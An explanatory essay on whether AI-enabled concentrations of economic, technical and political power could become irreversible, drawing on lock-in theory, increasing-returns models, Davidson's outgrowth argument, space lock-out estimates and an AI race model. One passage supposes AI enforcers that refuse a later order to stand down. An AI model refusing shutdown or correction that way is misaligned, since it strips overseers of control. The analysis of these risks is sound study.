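# Whether Concentrated Technological and Political Power Can Be Dispersed Again

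## What makes a concentration of power irreversible

Power is concentrated when one actor or a few hold most of some source of it, such as economic output, computing hardware, weapons or political office. Many past concentrations ended when rivals copied the leader's weapon or machine, a court broke up the company, or the ruler died and his heirs quarrelled. Some researchers argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could produce a concentration that never ends, because its holders would no longer need the soldiers, officials and workers whose cooperation earlier rulers and firms depended on. Judging that claim requires a definition of "irreversible", a word people use for several different situations.

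If every concentration of power eventually dissolves, a bad one harms people for years or decades, and the sensible policy is to shorten it and limit the damage. Prevention matters far more if one could be permanent, because nobody would get a second attempt. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, reserve the word "extreme" for this permanent case, in which AI lets a small group severely disempower most people in an order that "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

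Stead and Hobbs, adapting a definition from the sociologist Max Weber, define *power* as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist. A *capability transition* is a change in who can do what, such as when one state acquires a new weapon or one firm trains a much stronger AI model. A *power transition* is a change in who can decide outcomes. It may or may not follow a capability transition. For example, a firm with the best model in the world may still obey the courts and depend on its customers. Power can also move without any new capability, as when an army changes sides.

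Two more terms describe how concentrated power disperses. *Dilution* is a fall in the leader's share because others gain the same capability or a substitute for it. *Reversal* is the return to a system in which several independent actors can check one another, even if they are not the same actors as before. If a leader's share of world output fell from 60% to 40% but every rival remained too weak to refuse its demands, that would be dilution without reversal. A parliament that regains command of the army has reversed a concentration of office, although nobody has copied the leader's capabilities.

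### Concentration of what?

The claim that AI is concentrated is ambiguous unless it specifies what a few actors hold. *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* (Barnett, 2024) distinguishes three possibilities. Development is building the frontier models, meaning the most capable general models at a given date. Services are hosting those models and selling access to them. Control is deciding what tasks the systems carry out.

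Development, services and control can each become more or less concentrated independently of the others. One laboratory might build every leading model and license them to hundreds of hosts, or three hosts might serve the whole world while a billion customers each set their own tasks. Control would be most concentrated if every major system obeyed one person (Barnett's example is a US president with all of them in the chain of command). In 2024 Barnett thought that development was concentrating, that services were too, though on somewhat weaker evidence, and that control was still widely spread.

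A reader objected to Barnett's post that the three form a chain, in which whoever holds the models or the servers can cut everyone else off. Barnett replied that Amazon has the final say over the servers it rents out, but largely leaves its customers alone because it depends on their fees. He added that contracts and law could protect AI users as they protect bank depositors. He granted that a government might nationalise everything, in which case observers would have been wrong about who was in control.

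That answer preserves the distinction, but it makes diffuse control look fragile. If power includes getting one's way against resistance, the test is who prevails when host and customer conflict. The customer's control over a rented model counts as power only as long as the host needs the money or fears the court. Hardware matters for the same reason. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Those figures indicate who could cut off whom, but they aren't evidence that anyone has done so.

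### A leader's share with two resting points

A concentration of power can outlast its cause. One general reason is *hysteresis*, which means that undoing a change takes a larger push than causing it did. Iron, for example, stays magnetic after the field that magnetized it is gone.

A toy model with illustrative numbers shows how this could work for power. When a leader has less than 45% of the world's computing, rivals keep pace, and each year its share closes half the gap to 30%. When it has more than 45%, its size helps it grow further (economists call this increasing returns), and each year its share closes half the gap to 80%.

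Suppose a merger raises the leader's share from 30% to 46%. The share grows to 63% the next year and 71.5% the year after, and it levels off near 80% without further help. The merger added only 16 points, but reversing its effect requires forcing the share down by more than 35 points, from 80% to below 45%. If a government forces it down to 50% and stops, the share is back at 65% a year later and still rising.

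Steady pressure works no better unless it lasts. If the government takes 18 points from the leader every year, the leader's share falls from 80% to 62%, 53%, 48.5%, 46.3% and 45.1% over five years, and crosses the line only in the sixth. If the government had lost office after the fifth year, the leader would have recovered all the share it had lost.

The other way to reverse a concentration is to move the line. If copying becomes so easy that a leader needs an 85% share to sustain itself, a share of 80% is no longer stable and falls to 30% without anyone pushing it down. If copying later becomes hard again and the line returns to 45%, the share stays at 30%. So a reversal can last, just as a concentration can. This is *path dependence*, in which the later outcome depends on earlier events that could easily have gone differently.

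Economists have derived similar patterns from buyers' choices, but their models do not always have two resting points. Suleymanova and Wey (2008), in *Bertrand Competition in Markets with Network Effects and Switching Costs*, modelled two firms competing on price where customers benefit from using what others use and pay a cost to switch. With small switching costs, the market can end in monopoly or in sharing. With large ones it always ends in sharing, presumably because each firm keeps its existing customers. Consumers are certain to be trapped in one technology only when switching costs are intermediate. In *Modeling the dynamics of network technology adoption and the role of converters*, an entrant competes with an incumbent, and the market can again settle at several resting points, depending on the starting shares. Converters, which let users of one network reach the other, can allow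 a technology that would otherwise have vanished to become dominant.

In the toy model, however, a big enough push can always reverse the concentration. Hysteresis makes the required push larger, but the concentration is permanent only if, for some further reason, nobody ever pushes that hard. For instance, the leader's 80% share might also give it control of the government that was supposed to do the pushing.

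### Cannot, will not, or not in time

People who call a concentration irreversible may be making any of three claims.

People who call a concentration of power irreversible may mean that *nobody can reverse it*, so that no actor, including the holders of power, can restore independent checks. Taken literally, this is a very strong claim, because the holders can usually give power away, as a dictator does by abdicating. For the claim to be true, they would have to have made it impossible even for themselves to give up power, perhaps by handing enforcement to AI systems that would refuse a later order to stand down.

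Calling a concentration of power irreversible may mean that the people able to reverse it will not. The philosopher William MacAskill treats this possibility as central to the subject in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In the scenarios that worry him most, those in power could change their views and remake society but never do.

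Or they may mean that *reversal is possible but would take too long or require too much sacrifice*. The government in the toy model needed six years of heavy pressure. A real government might need sixty, or might have to fight a war it would rather avoid. For someone who lives and dies under the regime, this is as bad as permanence, but the claim is incomplete until its author specifies how long is too long and how much sacrifice is too much.

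The claim that nobody can reverse a concentration of power requires evidence about capabilities, while the claim that nobody will reverse it requires evidence about motives, including those of successors not yet born. The fact that a dictator could abdicate refutes the first claim but not the second.

### Lock-in and persistent path-dependence

Writers on AI usually call permanence *lock-in*. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) used the term for the point at which key aspects of the future become almost impossible to change. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a Forethought paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, does not adopt his definition. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people do.) Ord's definition depends on which actor has which options, and that is hard to settle in some cases. For example, if somebody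 built a system to dislike certain changes, it is unclear whether the system is unable to make them or unwilling.

They define a feature of the long-run future as locked in at a given time if it was notably uncertain before then and a much smaller set of outcomes has any non-trivial probability afterwards. They judge stability by the odds that an extremely well-informed observer would give after watching millions of similar civilisations, while still treating things like the weather as random. An ordinary person can therefore, without contradiction, be 50% confident that an institution is very stable.

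Under this definition, a future can be locked in even if power is not concentrated. The three authors give the example of many independent groups setting off into space in different directions, so that nobody can ever coordinate them again. Power would then be about as dispersed as it could be. Concentrated power also might not cause lock-in. MacAskill grants that a world dictator might later cede power or reflect at length on his values, so even total concentration could leave several futures open, although he thinks it would still narrow them. The three authors admit that their definition is weak in one respect, because it does not distinguish a ruler who rashly fixes his first idea from a society that has thought for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind.

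MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows but prefers the term *persistent path-dependence*, meaning effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan, and that predictably change how good one should expect the future to be. His first complaint about the term "lock-in" is that it makes people think of a state nobody can leave and overlook cases where the powerful could leave but choose to stay.

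One could instead call a society locked in whenever its state persists with high probability. A footnote in Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that contains the essay, gives the mathematical version, an absorbing state, which a random process can enter but never leave. But this definition seems to misclassify some societies. If "state" is defined loosely enough, a pleasant society that lasted for thousands of years would count as locked in, and if it is defined strictly, a society stuck in endless boom and bust would not. Some events also shape the long-run outcome without locking society into one state. MacAskill thinks that whether the United States or China comes out on top after the arrival of superintelligence might matter forever, even if the winner's system of government later changed dramatically.

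He concludes that lock-in is just a large amount of predictable path-dependence, with no sharp line where it begins. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by the founder of Formation Research, concedes that his term may be more precise but keeps "lock-in" because it is short and memorable.

MacAskill's term is a useful reminder that power could be dispersed after forty years of concentration, with independent checks fully restored, and some things fixed during that time could still be impossible to change.

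### The arithmetic of persistence

If a concentration of power has a chance *h* of being reversed each year, the probability that it survives *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*.

| Yearly chance of reversal | Half are gone after | Still standing after 100 years | Still standing after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 13% | practically none |
| 0.5% | 138 years | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 90% | 37% |
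| 0.001% | about 69,000 years | 99.9% | 99% |

So there is no need to believe that reversal is impossible in order to expect a concentration to outlast everybody now alive. A yearly chance of one in a thousand will do. Claims about deep time need much more. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it feasible for a dominant institution to pursue its goals for at least millions of years. For even odds of lasting one million, *h* has to average less than about one in 1.4 million. (They are arguing that somebody could build such an institution, and they say little about whether anybody will.)

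The dispute is therefore about the size of *h* and whether it stays constant. MacAskill expects it to fall through what he calls "lock-in escape velocity", in which a world government that is secure for ten years uses that time to secure itself for the next twenty, then uses those twenty to secure the next forty. Finnveden and his colleagues similarly argue that a dominant actor need not commit the resources for total stability at the outset, and can start with enough for a few decades.

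How much this helps depends on how fast the risk shrinks. Suppose a government has a 90% chance of surviving each stage, the first stage lasts ten years, and each later stage is twice as long as the one before. Ten stages cover 10,230 years, and the government survives them all with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. If the yearly risk stayed at its initial level of about 1%, the chance of lasting that long would be close to zero. But even with the falling yearly risk, the chance of survival approaches zero as the number of stages grows, so this government eventually falls. If the risk per stage instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance that the government *never* falls is about 81%. Strict permanence requires the yearly risks, added up over all future time, to come to a finite sum, so a government can prolong its hold on power without making it permanent.

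There are also reasons to expect *h* not to fall. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2022), responds to a book in which MacAskill rested much of his case for lock-in on AI systems being immortal. Hanson pointed out that firms, clubs, cities and nations are already roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly. Software does not die either, but it rots. A commenter added that firms also age, as founders leave and trade secrets leak out. These points count more against fixed values than against fixed power, since a company can abandon everything its founder believed and keep its monopoly. But they do cast doubt on any argument that infers "*h* is near zero" directly from "the ruler cannot die".

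Observed durability can also mislead, because the average risk among surviving concentrations can fall without any of them becoming more secure. Suppose half of all concentrations have a constant *h* of 2% and half have a constant *h* of 0.1%. After a century, about 87% of the survivors are of the durable kind, so the group's average yearly risk has fallen from 1.05% to about 0.34%.

### The burden of proof

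To call a concentration of power irreversible, one has to explain why the realistic ways of dispersing it would remain unavailable. It is not enough to show that power is concentrated, or that people have failed to disperse it by some date, however late. This standard is adapted from *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), which applies it to claims that humanity has permanently lost its influence over its own future. The paper is conceptual and estimates no probabilities, so it doesn't help estimate *h*.

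An argument that a concentration of power is permanent has to deal with every route by which it could end. Suppose there are four (rivals copy the leader, a law breaks it up, a new technology displaces it, its ruler falls) and each has an independent 0.5% chance of ending it in any year. Then *h* is about 2%, and half of such concentrations end within about 34 years. Even if someone proved that three of the routes no longer work, the fourth would still end half of them within 138 years. The real routes are probably not independent, though. A leader who controls the police might block courts, rivals and conspirators at once. A single argument could then cover several routes, provided its author shows how that control blocks each one.

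People who expect recovery also have to name at least one route to it that the leader's own power does not reach, and somebody with both the means and the motive to take it. The end of earlier concentrations shows that *h* was high under the conditions of the time, but those conditions may not last. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, in which the ball moves unpredictably but eventually comes to rest. He may be wrong that history is settling, but its long record of change is not evidence against him.

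## How an economic or technical lead can grow by itself

The toy model with two resting points assumed that a leader above a certain size keeps growing. Economies of scale, learning by doing, network effects and reinvested profit can all sustain such growth, but each can run out.

### Why size can pay

*Scale economies* arise when some costs do not depend on how much a firm sells. Suppose it costs 100 to develop a product and 1 to make each copy. A firm that sells 100 copies has an average cost of 2, and a rival that sells 50 has an average cost of 3, so at a price of 2.50 the larger firm makes a profit and the smaller one loses money. If they sell 1,000 and 500 copies instead, the average costs are 1.10 and 1.20, and the smaller firm can probably survive the difference. So the advantage shrinks as the market grows, unless development costs grow too.

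*Learning by doing* means that a producer's costs fall as it gains experience. If each doubling of total output cuts the cost of the next unit by 20%, a firm that has made four times as many units as its rival can make its next unit for 36% less. The rival can reach the same cost by making as many units, but by then the leader may have lowered its costs further. The advantage shrinks if the leader's know-how spreads to rivals, for instance when engineers change jobs.

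*Network effects* make a product more valuable to each user as others adopt it. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, gives the example of railways, which benefit more from a track gauge when more of their connecting lines use it. Anything that joins two networks, like the converters discussed earlier, weakens this effect.

*Reinvested profit* turns an advantage in cost or quality into an advantage in size, but it does not widen a lead by itself. If two firms worth 200 and 100 both earn 10% a year and reinvest it all, the ratio of their values stays at 2:1. If scale, learning or network effects let the larger firm earn 12% while the smaller earns 8%, the ratio grows to about 2.9:1 after ten years.

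### Arthur's adopters

The standard model of how such advantages develop among buyers comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur. He circulated it as a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983). According to IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued the working paper, it went through 14 rewrites before it became *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989).

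In Arthur's model, two technologies, A and B, do the same job. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks one technology and keeps it. Half the buyers lean towards A and half towards B, but everyone gets more out of a technology the more people already use it. Arthur left the payoffs as variables, but suppose for illustration that an A-leaning buyer gets 10 from A and 6 from B, a B-leaning buyer gets the reverse, and every earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its payoff.

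At first all buyers follow their own taste, so each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead over B by one. Once A is five ahead, a B-leaning buyer gets 1 more from A than from B and chooses A. From then on all buyers choose A, and its lead can only grow. The same happens with B if it gets five ahead. With these numbers, it takes 25 buyers on average for one technology to get five ahead. Each technology starts with an even chance of winning, but if A gets three ahead, its chance rises to 80%.

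Under increasing returns, the order in which buyers arrive can decide which technology takes the market. Suppose five buyers lean toward technology A and five toward technology B. If the five A-leaning buyers come first, all ten end up with A, and if the other five come first, all ten end up with B. If the two kinds alternate, each technology gets five buyers and neither has won yet. An economist who knew every buyer's tastes and both technologies' payoffs, but not the order of arrival, could predict that one technology would take the market, but not which one. Arthur calls the unknown details "historical small events" and argues that they do not average out under increasing returns.

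Reversing the lead also costs more the later it is attempted. When A is exactly five ahead, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 will bring the next B-leaning buyer back to B. After another hundred buyers have chosen A, the subsidy has to exceed 101. Arthur applies this to governments that want to keep two such technologies in use, such as road and rail freight. A small subsidy to the one that has fallen behind has no effect, while a large one can shift the whole market to it and drive out the other.

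A lead tends to shrink when adoption makes a technology less attractive. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as builders use up the good dam sites. Buyers then shift towards whichever technology is behind, and in the symmetrical case the market settles at an even split regardless of the order in which buyers arrive.

A simpler rule shows the same divide. Let *x* be A's current share, and suppose the next buyer chooses A with probability

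*x*^*a* / (*x*^*a* + (1 − *x*)^*a*).

This amounts to raising the odds in A's favour to the power *a*. With a 60% share, A's odds are 1.5 to 1. If *a* = 2, they become 2.25 to 1, so the next buyer chooses A with probability 69%, and A's share tends to grow. If *a* = 0.5, the odds fall to about 1.22 to 1, the probability is 55%, and A's share tends to shrink towards half. If *a* = 1, the probability is exactly 60%, and A's share tends neither to grow nor to shrink. Mathematicians study such rules as urns to which someone keeps adding coloured balls, and *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) lists Arthur's theory among the non-linear urn models.

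The age of the market matters as well as the exponent, because the same share is much easier to overturn early on. If A has 6 of the first 10 buyers and *a* = 2, there is about a 6% chance that the next three buyers all choose B and put it ahead. If A has 6,000 of 10,000, B needs 2,001 buyers in a row, or a longer run of luck that is about as unlikely.

Arthur noted that both technologies can survive, without lock-in, if the gains from experience level off or if buyers' circumstances differ enough. For example, two kinds of cotton-spinning machine shared the market until the 1920s because one worked with a wider range of cotton and mills had access to different grades. But Arthur also found that buyers can make lock-in worse if they adopt a technology because they expect it to win.

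Arthur also assumed that both technologies were open to everybody and that no seller could set their prices, so lock-in gives nobody power in his model. For example, a country where everybody drives on the left is locked in to that convention, but no firm collects rent from it. Arthur's result can lead to concentrated power only if someone owns the technology and can charge for access or refuse it. An owner can also cut prices early to reach the lock-in barrier first, and so can a rival.

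### The keyboard dispute

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. As Arthur tells it, Christopher Sholes found in 1873 that an alphabetical layout made his typewriter jam, so he rearranged the letters to make the typing bars come up from different directions. The Remington factory made about a thousand machines with the new layout. Employers bought the machines, typists learned the layout, teachers taught it, and other manufacturers adopted it. August Dvorak invented another layout in 1932 that supporters reported to be 35% faster, but it never became widely used.

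The economic historian Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard a famous example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). In his account, employers wanted machines that typists already knew, and typists wanted to learn the machine that most employers had. Converting a machine to QWERTY was also cheaper than retraining a typist. Each choice was sensible, but together they preserved a layout designed around a mechanical fault that later machines did not have.

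Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that nobody had shown QWERTY to be much worse. The most impressive figures for Dvorak's layout came from a poorly controlled wartime US Navy study in which Dvorak himself seems to have been involved. A government test in 1956 found no advantage that would justify retraining typists. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that if a switch were worth its cost, somebody could have made money by organising it.

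That reply is strong enough that the keyboard is not an established case of an inferior standard being locked in. Many people still treat it as one. IIASA and *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* both cite QWERTY and the VHS videotape as inferior winners without mentioning the dispute. The reply weakens the case for the mechanism much less, since both sides accept that the market settled on one keyboard. Whether the winner was the best available also matters less for power than for efficiency. If one firm had owned the best possible keyboard and typists could not switch to another, the firm would have had just as strong a hold over them.

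If QWERTY was about as good as its rivals, its survival is weak evidence of how well a locked-in standard would resist a clearly better rival.

### From revenue to computing and back

AI developers might benefit from several of these mechanisms at once. People worry about a loop in which a developer with more revenue buys more computing power and uses it to train better models and run more copies of them. Some of those copies would do AI research, making the next model cheaper or better, and better models would bring in more revenue.

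A lead grows only if the gains survive the whole circuit. Suppose a firm with 1% more revenue than its rival buys 1% more computing, that 1% more computing yields 0.5% more capability, and that 1% more capability earns 1.5% more revenue. Multiplying the three gives 0.75. A 2:1 lead in revenue becomes 2^0.75, or about 1.7:1, after one circuit, and 1.5:1 after two. If 1% more computing yields 0.8% more capability instead, the product is 1.2, and the lead widens to 2.3:1 and then 2.7:1. (These are toy numbers. The product plays the same part as the exponent *a* in the adoption rule.)

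Returns could diminish at any step. When a leader orders more chips than factories can make, it bids up their price. Its rivals may not need revenue to keep up if investors will lend them the money. Customers may not pay for extra capability, especially if a cheaper model already does what they need.

How much capability a developer gets from its computing depends partly on what it can gain by using more computing on a single task. James Tillman's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, which Forethought published in November 2026, distinguishes two kinds of model. Some stop improving once they use more computing on a task than they did in training. Others keep improving well beyond that level, and Tillman describes them by a ceiling (the multiple of the training level at which improvement stops) and a slope (how fast they improve past the training level, compared with before). With a ceiling of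 20, a developer gains nothing more by using 100 times the training level instead of 20. He thinks developers began to master the second kind only within the previous year, perhaps only in some fields, and he expects the slope to fall when models use very large amounts of computing.

If the ceiling is high, a rich developer could use an enormous amount of computing on one valuable problem, such as finding a more efficient way to train AI, without first paying for many training tasks of that size. This is how AI-run research could strengthen the loop. This effect could weaken too, because the easiest improvements tend to come first and testing an idea takes computing that the developer could have used for something else.

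Even with this loop, a rival may keep improving and may learn from the leader. How large the leads and spending of actual AI firms have been is a separate empirical question.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Tom Davidson applies the argument to whole economies in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative and tentative. He asks whether economic growth alone could give a country what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination. He sets aside war, including attacks by other countries to stop the leader.

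Under ordinary exponential growth, a lead cannot grow by itself. If two economies both grow at 3% a year and one is twice the size of the other, it will still be twice the size in a century. Davidson's argument depends on growth speeding up as an economy gets larger. An economy cannot currently manufacture more workers, but it could if AI and robots were able to do both cognitive and physical work. It could then use its output to buy more labour, which would produce more output. Davidson expects this feedback to keep accelerating growth, though he acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

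The standard way to write this is

d*Y*/d*t* = *aY*^(1 + *b*),

where *Y* is output, *t* is time, *a* sets the overall pace and *b* says how growth depends on size. The growth rate is *aY*^*b*. When *b* is zero it is the same for everyone, when *b* is positive the larger economy grows faster, and when *b* is negative the smaller one does. Here is the ratio between two economies that start at sizes 2 and 1 with *a* = 0.1, again as toy numbers:

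| Time | *b* = −0.5 | *b* = 0 | *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.89 | 2 | 2.67 |
| 4 | 1.81 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.9 | 1.78 | 2 | 51 |

With *b* = 1, each economy's size is *Y*₀/(1 − *aY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is its starting size. At *t* = 4, the leader's size is 10 and the follower's is about 1.67. At *t* = 4.9, their sizes are 100 and about 1.96. The formula makes the leader infinitely large at *t* = 5, so it must stop being accurate before then.

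The follower is in a better position than the last column suggests, because it stays five units of time behind the leader throughout. It reaches size 2, where the leader began, at *t* = 5, and from there it would follow exactly the leader's path. The ratio rises so steeply because the leader grows so much in those five units. If the leader hits some limit and stops growing, the follower catches up five units later, unless the leader has used the interval to stop it.

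The leader also has to outgrow the rest of the world combined. Countries that trade with each other form something closer to a single economy, so Davidson reasons that the larger trading bloc grows faster. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it grew on its own while the other countries traded with each other, they would outgrow it. He concludes that a country or bloc first needs more than half of world output. The United States and its allies already have that much. Davidson finds it plausible that a country leading in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold in the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (Eight times 25% is more than 100%, so the comparison presumably applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's.)

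However, no country makes everything it needs. If the United States suddenly stopped trading with the Dutch company ASML, it would have to try to rediscover how to build the machines that make advanced chips. Davidson answers that if every country's output fell to a third of its previous level, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half. The leader could instead cut trade gradually, or threaten to cut it to get better terms. If economies were doubling every year or faster, they would soon recover the lost output.

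His answer depends on the losses being equal, which they might not be. Suppose the leader starts with an output of 60 and everyone else has 40. If the leader's output falls to 20 while the others, who can still trade among themselves, fall only to 30, the leader has just 40% of the total and the rest of the world pulls ahead.

### Whether followers can copy fast enough

Davidson is least sure about diffusion, because countries behind the frontier can copy technologies that the leader had to invent. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, drew on training techniques that American companies had developed. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, a published graph of how performance rose with computing power was already a useful clue. Competitors can also train a model on the outputs of one they have bought access to, or take apart a robot they have bought.

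The leader's own companies would do much to spread its advantage to other countries. AI supplies cognitive work, which is worth most when combined with factories, raw materials and manual workers, and most of those are outside any one country. In Davidson's example, workers in German factories build robots with guidance from American AI, so the robots that build the next generation are in Germany. If several American AI firms compete for the German business, the Germans may keep most of the gain. If there is only one, it could charge monopoly prices and might eventually buy up the factories.

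To prevent this, a government would have to forbid profitable sales and accept lower output at home in exchange for a larger share of future world output. He argues that a leader with more than half of world output could outgrow the rest if it made a large, coordinated effort to block diffusion, but he does not know whether any leader would. American companies compete with each other, and many Americans would object to impoverishing friendly democracies. He thinks the most likely case is that the United States and its allies extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power in a coup might also try, and could use obedient AI systems to enforce its restrictions on the economy.

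Members of a dominant bloc might also hesitate because they fear being outgrown later themselves. If 51 of 100 equal parties can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Anyone unsure of being in the final group might prefer that nobody start. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could overcome this fear, and within one country the government could forbid a breakaway.

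One critic objected that this account makes diffusion look too easy. Leaks and reverse engineering happen at human speed, so if AI made the leader's research a hundred times faster, a six-month lag would equal about fifty years of ordinary progress. By the time engineers elsewhere had copied a product, it would be obsolete. Spying would also yield little, since few humans would know anything worth stealing.

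Davidson replied that copiers would have AI too, and he saw no reason why it should speed up invention more than copying, since copiers start with more clues. The critic, however, was picturing a world in which only one country had superhuman AI, while Davidson had assumed that foreign firms could rent good AI. Davidson conceded that with a six-month gap during a very fast burst of AI progress, reverse engineering might well be too slow. But he argued that followers would soon have AI about as good once the burst levelled off, and that they would have time to catch up if building up factories and robots took many more years. The critic expected the build-up of factories and robots to overlap with the burst and give the leader most of the useful economy within months.

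Davidson also thought an existing firm like ASML could hold out for a large share of the profits, because it could wait six months and deal with the runner-up instead. But the critic thought a leader with superhuman AI could poach ASML's suppliers and staff, buy the company or hack it.

How far a lead grows depends mainly on how quickly machines can make more machines, as Davidson's calculation for a single company shows. In his example, a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before a rival catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubles every month, it has $512 trillion after nine months and has overtaken the rest of the world. If it doubles every year, which is roughly what Davidson expects soon after AGI, the company has about $1.7 trillion. He judged the company case unlikely,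 though he later added that it looked more plausible if the lead is measured from after AI has rapidly improved its own software. One advantage a company has over a country is that, as a single seller, it can more easily refuse trades that would help others catch up.

### Unclaimed resources in space

A leader that outgrew everyone would still face the limit in the toy equation, where a follower five units behind catches up once the leader stops. Davidson answers that the leader could use the interval to claim resources that nobody owns yet, such as the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. If a country held 90% of world output when it became possible to industrialise the solar system, and claimed 90% of the new resources, it would keep that share after losing its technological lead.

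In that version, grabbing resources preserves an imbalance without increasing it. A country with 60% of output would end up with nearly everything only if being first brought disproportionate rewards, and Davidson leaves open whether it does. A reader commenting on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* guessed that space might not matter, because Earth has so much room for growth that accelerating growth would settle the contest before anyone left the planet.

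Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) estimate in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* that a first mover could make a comparable presence in space $49–73 billion more expensive for a follower by occupying the best orbits and lunar sites. This would add 5–7% to a build costing about $1 trillion, which would not keep out a determined rival. A first mover might keep rivals out by force, using satellites that shoot down rockets as they take off from today's launch sites. Such a system would cost about $150–390 billion to set up, or $0.6–1.6 trillion over twenty years. The United States is already pursuing a similar system for missile defence, known as Golden Dome.

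Rivals could launch many rockets at once, destroy the satellites or threaten war on Earth. Stone and colleagues take the danger seriously enough to estimate what the interceptors would cost, but they think a well-resourced follower could probably catch up. They give about a 5% chance that shutting rivals out leads to a decisive strategic advantage, about 10% that space merely mirrors the balance of power on Earth, and the remaining 85% to a large but recoverable lead. These are judgements about an industry that hardly exists. By their figure, space accounts for about 0.6% of the world economy, and much of that is communications and navigation.

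The United States is best placed to try. SpaceX carried more than 80% of all mass launched to orbit in 2025, according to Pethokoukis (2026) in *SpaceX and the economics of space*. In a November 2026 Forethought podcast, *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)*, Parrack and Davidson discussed why Starship, the company's giant reusable rocket, could give the country around 99% of global launch capacity, and whether it could then stop others from following. An early arrival would also get more chances to learn from its mistakes, and could build with material already in space instead of lifting it from Earth. Rivals could jam or hack the interceptors, blind them with lasers from the ground or strike the launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability to lock rivals out but not to use it.

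A few days later, on 14 November, Starship's upper stage returned from orbit and its launch tower caught it, a first for a fully reusable second stage. Cheap and frequent flights may still be far off. One reader of Forethought's newsletter gave a less than 5% chance of daily launches, or of a price of $100 per kilogram, by 2032.

The American lead in space launch also belongs to a company, SpaceX, and only indirectly to the country. Dreier (2026) reports in *Starship's triumph and Vulcan's failure* that the American government and SpaceX's commercial competitors now depend on SpaceX to reach orbit, that the alternatives are all delayed or grounded, and that the company seems more interested in launching its own satellites and data centres than other people's. If the government wanted to keep its rivals out of space, it would first need SpaceX's cooperation.

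## How competition pushes actors towards concentration

Suppose two AI developers would both prefer that both survive, but each believes that whichever gets far enough ahead could shut the other out. Neither can protect itself by holding back, so both hurry, and they may end up with a single dominant developer, an outcome neither would have chosen at the start. Competition can also disperse power by taking away a leader's profits and staff.

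### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety precautions *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

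In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. They call *e* enmity. When it is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model also has a parameter µ, and the larger it is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.

In a race between two teams, with *e* and µ both equal to 1, neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team then cuts its safety level, *s*, by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point, which adds about 0.01 to its expected payoff. The cut also adds a 1% risk of disaster, but only in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, so this risk lowers its expected payoff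 by only about 0.005. Both teams therefore keep cutting until *s* = 0.5, where a win is worth half as much and a further cut gains nothing. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Each team still wins half the time, but the winner now causes a disaster half the time, so each team's expected payoff has fallen to 0.25.

In general, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose *s* = µ/(*en*), or full precautions if that comes to more than 1. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so weaker teams take bigger risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the best team always wins, and it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. (Both formulas also stop at 1.) For µ = 2, the chance of disaster works out as follows:

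| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

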